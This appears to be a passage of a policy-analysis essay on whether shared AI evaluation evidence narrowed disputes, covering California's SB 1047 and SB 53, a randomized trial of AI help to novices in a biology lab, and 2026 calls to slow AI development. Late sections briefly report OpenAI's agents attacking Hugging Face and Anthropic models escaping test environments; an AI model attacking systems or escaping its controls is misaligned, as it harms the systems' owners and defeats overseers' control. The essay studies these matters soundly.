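The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators receive only what each investigation needs, not an employee's general access. That seems right, but the four claims are specific enough for Apollo to find evidence against them, which makes its work more useful than a general opinion on whether OpenAI is careful.

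It is too early to tell whether embedded evaluators will produce findings that all sides accept. METR now works with both companies, so it could in principle judge them by the same standard. But the METR staff inside Anthropic cannot share what they learn even with colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Readers will often have to trust evaluators whose evidence they cannot see, whereas the institutes that tested Llama could inspect each other's code and find the mistake.

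### What the tests leave out

The joint exercises cover some of the harms that AI ethics researchers study. They tested whether models protect people's privacy, and the results suggest that speakers of some languages get weaker protection than English speakers. But they did not test whether AI systems discriminate between applicants for jobs or loans.

Some harms depend less on the model than on who uses it. A bank could use an accurate model to decide on loans and give rejected applicants no way to appeal, and a test of the model alone would not detect the problem. The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have so far concentrated on misbehaving models, safeguards and dangerous weapons. An ethics researcher could accept all their results and still think they had studied the wrong questions.

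The institutes have also agreed first on the easier parts of testing. Their 2026 guidance covers tests that software can grade and leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, and how to interpret results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to work on agents next. It also describes the French institute's advice that evaluators with limited resources first ask which results would change the next decision, which is close to looking for a crux.

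On the whole, the measurements agree well when a task has a definite answer and the testers can inspect each other's methods. They agree less well when the tests involve agents, and least when someone has to judge whether an action was harmful. None of the four exercises tested whether a model could copy itself and evade shutdown, which was the most useful crux in FRI's study.

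## Whether policy disagreements narrowed after the evidence was shared

Government institutes can now test the same AI model and get similar scores, and experts who disagree have written long reports together. But neither helps a legislature much if people who accept the same findings still want different laws.

### What would count as proof

In the most convincing test, researchers would ask people about a particular law, have them work through the evidence with their opponents, and then ask them about the same law again. A randomly assigned comparison group would answer the same questions without taking part in the discussion, because people also change their minds when they read the news. The law has to stay the same because someone who opposes a strict bill one year and supports a mild one the next may not have changed their mind.

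Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 80% of people who fear an AI catastrophe support a licensing law at the start, compared with 30% of sceptics. The gap is 50 percentage points. Two months later it is 40 points among those who worked together and 45 points in the comparison group. The joint work then accounts for

(50 − 40) − (50 − 45) = 5 points

and other events account for the remaining five.

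No published study of AI appears to meet these conditions. FRI's eight-week study had no comparison group, and neither it nor the Harvard survey asked about a particular law. Većkalov and colleagues used a comparison group and asked about public action, but they studied climate change.

The next best evidence comes from policy disputes during which new findings appeared. These disputes are harder to interpret because the bills, the AI models and the political situation changed along with the evidence.

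### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models. CalMatters (2024) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, the startup investor Y Combinator and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the bill's opponents. They argued that compliance costs would hurt the industry, especially startups, and that fear of legal liability would discourage companies from releasing open models. The Center for AI Safety and Elon Musk supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), and so did the newspaper's editorial board.

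Some of the objections had little to do with how dangerous AI is. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of state ones, according to Fortune (2024). Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and other Democrats feared that the bill would threaten California's lead in AI. A study of what a model can do would not have resolved either objection.

Anthropic's position shifted during the summer, after Wiener revised the bill partly on the company's advice (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The new version replaced a planned regulatory agency with a board inside an existing one. It also stopped treating researchers as the developers of an open model if they had spent less than $10 million adapting it (TechRepublic, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). Anthropic then offered cautious support, while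 OpenAI remained opposed (Axios, *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*, 2024). Because the bill had become milder, Anthropic could have come to support it without changing its view of the danger.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, calls "an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry". In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting. He wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie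 Endowment to lead a group of experts to advise him.

### The expert report and SB 53

The group published a draft in March 2025 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report took no position on any bill, but found that evidence of some severe risks had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Everyone who discussed thresholds based on computing power agreed that these had significant flaws, but they still disagreed about whether to put them in a law. Some considered the thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

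In July, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to make large AI developers publish their safety practices. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the expert report "perhaps gave the green light". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the stricter version of the same law.

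The table compares them, using the account by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
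| Safety measures | Security against theft, the ability to shut a model down completely, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | The developer writes its own safety rules, publishes them and follows them |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors | The developer says how far outsiders took part |
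| Changing who is covered | A new state board | The legislature, with advice from the state's technology department |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

For a model that needed $100 million worth of computing, the fine for a first offence under SB 1047 could have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. SB 1047 would have punished developers whose models killed people, damaged property or threatened public safety, while SB 53 punishes those who fail to publish the required documents, make misleading statements or break their own safety rules.

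### Did evidence or a milder bill reduce the conflict?

The state senate votes are a poor guide to whether disagreements narrowed, because the important disagreements were among companies, researchers and the governor. Senators had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, so few of them needed persuading. They passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), before the experts had finished their report and before Wiener added the transparency rules.

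The California Chamber of Commerce softened its position. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the Chamber and its allies strongly opposed SB 1047 and wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. A year later the Chamber opposed SB 53 "unless amended", which implied that it would accept some version of the bill.

By then legislators had made several changes to the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

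Some of these changes went against the experts' advice. *The California Report* called outside evaluation a key way to make AI companies more transparent. It also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build a highly influential model. On both points, legislators gave more weight to the industry's objections than to the report.

Newsom's own decision is also hard to explain by evidence alone. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to the largest models and does not consider where people use a system, and most of its duties apply only to large companies. If these features had been his main reasons for vetoing SB 1047, he would have had good reason to veto SB 53 too. SB 53's lighter burden on companies more likely explains his change of position.

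The experts still had some influence. They recommended that developers publish their safety practices, that somebody collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers, and SB 53 includes all three measures. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says the bill adopts key elements of their report, and the bill's sponsors said the report "forms the foundation" for it. The report may also have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill. He had demanded a scientific basis, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) could present the experts who wrote the report as leaders in the field, with Li as the "godmother of AI".

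The report and the milder bill partly overlap as explanations, because the experts had recommended mild measures. The experts may have helped by finding rules that people with different estimates of the danger could accept. Tom, the cautious legislator in the earlier example, would have voted against a licensing law and for a disclosure law, though his estimate of the chance of disaster stayed at 2%.

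A better test would have been to offer Newsom and the companies an unchanged SB 1047 again in 2025. If they had accepted it, the new evidence would have been a much more plausible cause of their change in position.

### Who was still unhappy

The new evidence did not satisfy everyone who had asked for it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that SB 53 would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" at the expense of "actual, demonstrable harms". In the same letter, it objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold, which is not in the final law. The Assembly committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

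The state senate's list of opponents of SB 53 includes several technology trade associations but not Google, Meta or OpenAI. The companies may have come to accept the bill, or they may have preferred to let the associations speak for them.

Supporters of the law included AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, along with labour unions, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy. These groups had quite different priorities, and their shared support for the law does not mean that they had come to agree about which risks matter most.

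SB 53 ended the dispute over what California should do that year, but people who wanted stricter rules soon reopened the argument over how strict the law should be, this time at the national level. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the authorities would have to learn of violations from news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

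### Marginal risk becomes law

SB 53 did adopt one idea from the research on open models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A developer would not have to treat a chatbot's answer as a catastrophic risk if the same answer were in a public textbook.

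This is a test of marginal risk, but Kapoor and colleagues included closed AI models in their baseline, and the California law does not. Under the law, the other source must be something "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. The exclusion therefore does not apply if the only other source of the information is a rival's chatbot, even though another company has already created that danger.

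SB 53 also avoids the question of whether developers of open models should be liable for what other people do with them, which SB 1047's opponents had feared. The comments on the experts' draft show that researchers had not resolved this question. Some stressed that openness improves safety and transparency, and others stressed its dangers. Many recognised both and recommended the same federal study as a place to start.

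### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Much of the dispute over open models is about whether AI helps an amateur make a biological weapon more than the internet already does. For a long time, the evidence was mostly about written answers. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also produced detailed instructions, but the exercise did not show whether a novice could follow them in a laboratory.

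In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison between novices with AI and novices with only the internet. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

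The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, this difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

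Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI would succeed, compared with 12% of those without it. The tasks were much harder than they or the researchers had expected, and few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues estimate that, as a result, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this pooled analysis after the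 trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### How each side can read the trial

Someone who thinks open models add little danger can emphasise the main measure and the failed predictions. As sceptics of such tests had suspected, a high score on a biology test did not lead to success in the laboratory.

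Someone who is more worried can emphasise the progress on individual steps. They can also point out that participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. A trained biologist might notice a wrong answer that a novice would follow, and so might gain more from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, especially as models improve.

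Both readings are consistent with the data, and the choice between them depends partly on which side has the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The trial, which included Claude Opus 4 among its models, did not rule this out either, but a critic of the safeguards could accurately reply that it also did not show they were necessary.

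Even an agreement made in advance would not have removed the problem. The trial closely resembles the test Karnofsky wanted for his if-then commitment, which would take effect if a model gave a novice more than perhaps a 10% chance of success with a catastrophic weapon. The AI group's success rate was about half that, but a result from only 77 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the chance of completing a real weapon would be lower, but a determined group might spend years on the work instead of eight weeks.

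The trial is partly relevant to open models, even though the participants used closed ones. With their safety filters off, the closed models were roughly comparable to equally capable open models whose users had removed the protections. But someone with an open model could also retrain it on biology or connect it to specialised tools, and the trial did not test that.

The trial did narrow the range of reasonable estimates. Anyone who had thought that mid-2025 models would make novices five times as successful at typical laboratory tasks should now think this unlikely, and anyone who was certain that the models offered no help should now be less sure. Two people who started from those extremes would now have closer estimates, but they could still disagree about whether a company should release an open model, because they could disagree about whether a 1.4-fold increase in a very small chance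 of mass killing is acceptable.

Interests were less of an obstacle in this trial than in California. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on preventing biological disasters. The researchers consulted them on the design but did not let them control it. If either side had paid for the trial alone, the other would have had an easy reason to dismiss the result.

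The trial came too late to affect SB 53, which had taken effect seven weeks before the results appeared. There is also no good evidence that the trial has changed anyone's position on open models. Testing this would require asking the same people about the same release rule before and after they read the results.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 some of the people building AI asked for slower progress. Employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay came 17 days after OpenAI, METR and Redwood had published their reports on an attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face earlier that year. Also in September, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper with scientists from AI laboratories.

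The attack was both a shock and a source of evidence, so the order of events cannot show whether the shock or the evidence had more effect. Asking whether anyone gave up an earlier position is more useful.

Hinton and Bengio did not have to change their views to take part. Both had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Bengio had called for a pause earlier. It is more surprising that laboratory scientists and other employees took part, since slower progress could cost their employers money. But people who were already worried are more likely to sign such a letter or join such a paper, so neither the letter nor the paper shows that opinion inside the companies had changed.

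Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. He had also signed the extinction statement, and Anthropic had supported both California bills, so his proposals extended a position he already held. The incidents may well have influenced him, particularly because Anthropic's own models had got out of their test environments.

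Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one a company can most easily take alone. A company that slows down may lose customers to its rivals, but it can keep its position if they slow down too. An executive can therefore sincerely call for everyone to slow down while their own company continues at full speed, so such a call is weak evidence that they have raised their estimate of the danger.

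Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). He did not have to abandon OpenAI's 2024 opposition to SB 1047, because that bill would have been a binding state law and his 2026 offer was voluntary. He had learned what OpenAI's agents could do, but he also had a strong commercial reason to reassure customers and governments after the attack. The agreements OpenAI signed with evaluators in November gave them less access than he had promised.

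Mark Zuckerberg had access to the same public reports but reached a different conclusion. Three days after Amodei's essay, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta had also opposed SB 1047. Meta's agents had not attacked Hugging Face, so Zuckerberg had less to explain than Altman did.

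The White House shifted its position slightly on outside checks and hardly at all on binding limits. On 29 September President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The same day, he signed the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors with six technology companies. NDTV Profit (2026) lists Meta and OpenAI among them, so Altman and Zuckerberg could support the same document two weeks after disagreeing about a slowdown. As in California, people who disagreed about a stricter measure supported one with light requirements.

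The attack also exposed a drawback of the compromise in California. Legislators wanted SB 53 to produce evidence about dangerous AI, but it may not have required a report on the most important incident of its first year. They had narrowed the law so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. A loss of control, for example, must kill or injure someone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An attack on a company's computers that began in a cybersecurity test and injured nobody might not meet any of these definitions.

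The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI had made with outside evaluators by mid-November do not limit how fast either company may build its next model. Researchers could still learn whether the evaluators' evidence changes anyone's mind about policy by asking the same legislators and AI researchers about a specific law before and after the evaluators publish their findings.
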